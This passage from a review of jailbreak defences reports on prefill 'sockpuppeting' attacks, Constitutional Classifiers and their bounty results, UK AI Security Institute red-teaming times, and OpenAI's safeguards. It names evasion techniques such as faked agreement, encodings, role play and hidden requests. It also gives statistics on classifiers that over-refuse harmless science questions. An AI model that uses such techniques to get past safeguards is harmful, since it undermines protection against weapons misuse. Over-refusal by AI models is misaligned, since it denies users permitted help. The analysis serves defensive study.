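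Once the attack had stopped working, raising the share of refusals in the training data from 5% to 30% nearly tripled over-refusal with no further gain against the attack. Even the 22% over-refusal rate is not far above that of Llama 3 8B, a model Meta released for general use, which refused 19% of the same harmless requests and was still vulnerable to 27% of the attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more training data to improve the trade-off, and later results from Xue and colleagues with closely matched harmless examples suggest that they are right.

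### Closing an input channel

Sometimes a developer can stop a technique without training anything. Some programming interfaces let the caller write the first words of the model's reply, which the model then continues. This feature, called prefill, lets programmers control the format of an answer, but attackers also use it to make the model seem to have already agreed to a harmful request.

In April 2026, Kien Do of the security company Trend Micro published a test of this technique, *Sockpuppeting*, with 14 versions of the attack and 420 attempts per model. Three models scored 0% because the service rejected any request that ended with a prefilled reply. They were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 8B as hosted by Amazon. The other seven models accepted the prefilled text, and the attack succeeded on 0.5% to 15.7% of attempts. (The article refers to 11 models but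 lists results for ten.)

No rewording could make the technique work on those three models on those services, because the attack never reached the models. The models themselves may still be as vulnerable as before. In the paper that introduced the attack, its success rate was up to 77.1% on Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 0% in Trend Micro's test. Common software for running open models locally accepts prefilled replies by default, so its users have to add the protection themselves.

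The low rates on some of the other models are hard to interpret because the article gives no results for the same requests without a prefilled reply. According to Do, every model that accepted a prefilled reply was at least partly vulnerable. But GPT-4o mini complied in only 2 of 420 attempts, and it might have done so without the prefill too.

Anthropic removed prefill, which let programmers write the start of the model's answer, from its Claude 4.6 models. This fix takes away a useful feature but doesn't cause over-refusal, and Anthropic recommends other ways to control the format of answers. Few techniques depend on something so easy to replace. Role play and multi-turn escalation need only ordinary messages, which a chatbot has to accept. Even with prefill, whether the fix stops the whole technique depends on how the technique is described. An attacker who can no longer write an agreeable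 opening can still ask the model to write one, as Wei and colleagues did in 2023.

### Judging what the user is asking for

A developer can also focus more on the information an attacker wants than on how they ask for it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for Anthropic's models. The system starts from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For example, it permits explaining school chemistry but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to write many requests and answers of both kinds, and Anthropic trains two classifiers on them.

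One classifier reads the user's input, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. The second classifier repeatedly estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the model if the estimate is too high. The system's training data includes translations, paraphrases and known styles of jailbreak, so it takes some account of an attack's form. But it can also block an unfamiliar kind of attack if it recognises the subject.

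Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. To qualify, a single method had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded, even when the researchers required only half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

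The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that this version reduced the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The contest result therefore comes from the prototype and the low refusal rate from the later version, so quoting them together makes the defence look better than either test showed.

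In February 2025, Anthropic let the public spend a week trying to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent a total of about 3,700 hours. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants or teams did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four $55,000 in all.

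The most successful strategies included encodings, role play and replacing suspicious words with innocent ones. These old techniques still worked against a defence meant to make them irrelevant, though only after hundreds of people had searched for versions that worked. The rules also favoured the attackers, because an automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. Outside a contest, Anthropic could have responded to the first success, much as Peng and colleagues propose.

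#### The later classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the weaknesses Anthropic found next. Attackers had scattered a request among harmless material or made the model disguise its answer, so that neither the request nor the answer looked dangerous on its own. A defence that looks for forbidden content encourages attackers to hide it.

Attackers who hide content to get past the classifiers may receive much worse answers. Two attacks of this type lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The difference between those two results suggests that other versions might lower the score less.

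Anthropic's response was a classifier that reads the answer together with the request that led to it. This was more robust but cost 50% more to run, so the company then built cheaper versions. In the latest one, a probe, which is a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, checks every conversation. It passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

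final score = 0.55 × (probe's score) + 0.45 × (classifier's score)

The probe and the larger classifier tend to make different mistakes, so an attack that deceives one will often fail against the other.

Anthropic paid people to attack each version. In the table, a serious attack is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

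| Version | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The trend is encouraging, but there were few jailbreaks. If the latest version were no better than the first in the table, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The questions, payments and protected model also changed between some tests.

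None of the paid participants found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two versions. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found some for the earlier of the two, using automated tools and considerable effort. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced a fully automated attack that had succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers and against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Contests with human participants may therefore overstate how well these systems resist a well-equipped attacker. The same caution applies to Anthropic's more recent bounty for Fable 5, which ran for more than 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak.

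#### Who bears the over-refusal

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in the original study. They measured a much smaller improvement themselves, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

All these rates are also shares of total traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. If 1% of conversations concerned biology or chemistry and all the mistaken refusals fell on those, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean refusing 5% of them. There is some reason for concern about this, since the study's probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

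Fable 5 had a problem of this kind. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes independent tests in which the system flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and switched to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced an update that reduced such switches for biology by about 85% in the company's tests. If the protection remained as strong, most of those switches came from imprecise classifiers and were not needed to stop attacks.

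Responding quickly to new attacks can make this problem worse. After complaints about another set of Fable 5's safeguards, which restrict help with developing advanced AI models, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) to expect "more false positives as we refine these classifiers".

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures robustness by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system, while the later one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. By the time of the report, the Institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

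If an expert had to invent something new, the public techniques had presumably stopped working on that system, at least in the forms the expert knew. This is indirect evidence that developers can stop more than individual prompts. But the comparison covers only two unnamed systems, which may come from different companies, and the Institute did not try the same technique on both.

Only the first attacker has to spend seven hours searching, because someone who finds a universal jailbreak can use it for many requests and share it with others until the developer notices. A longer search therefore protects the public better when the developer also responds quickly.

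The added protection often covers only one subject. In the talk summarised in *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who works at the Institute, reported that jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The Institute also found that systems were often much easier to jailbreak for requests outside biology. Classifiers that judge content would be expected to produce this gap, because a technique they block on one subject can still work on others, as happened with Grok 4.5.

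Greater capability alone does not seem to make models robust. The Institute compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public contest, and the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The Institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. Downloadable models remain especially easy to attack because whoever runs them can switch off the classifiers.

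The Institute's experts sometimes have help that ordinary attackers lack. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, models with some protections removed, and access to its safety monitors' reasoning for tests of its biological safeguards. If the published times reflect similar access, an outsider would probably need longer.

The newest results, which concern cybersecurity, are less reassuring. The security company Penligent, summarising OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6, reports that the Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the model's 2026 release, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and fixed them, but the Institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. That forecast fits the surface-fix explanation, though it does not come from a retest.

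Besides fixing attacks that others reported, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks and planned to continue after release. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's combinations of public techniques produced no universal attack on GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. The two findings are compatible if OpenAI had stopped most forms of the public techniques and experts who could study the system and adapt to it still found new ones.

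For its next model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also used new training methods to make the model itself more robust. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is good evidence of a fix for whole techniques only if OpenAI wrote new test attacks for Astra instead of reusing old ones.
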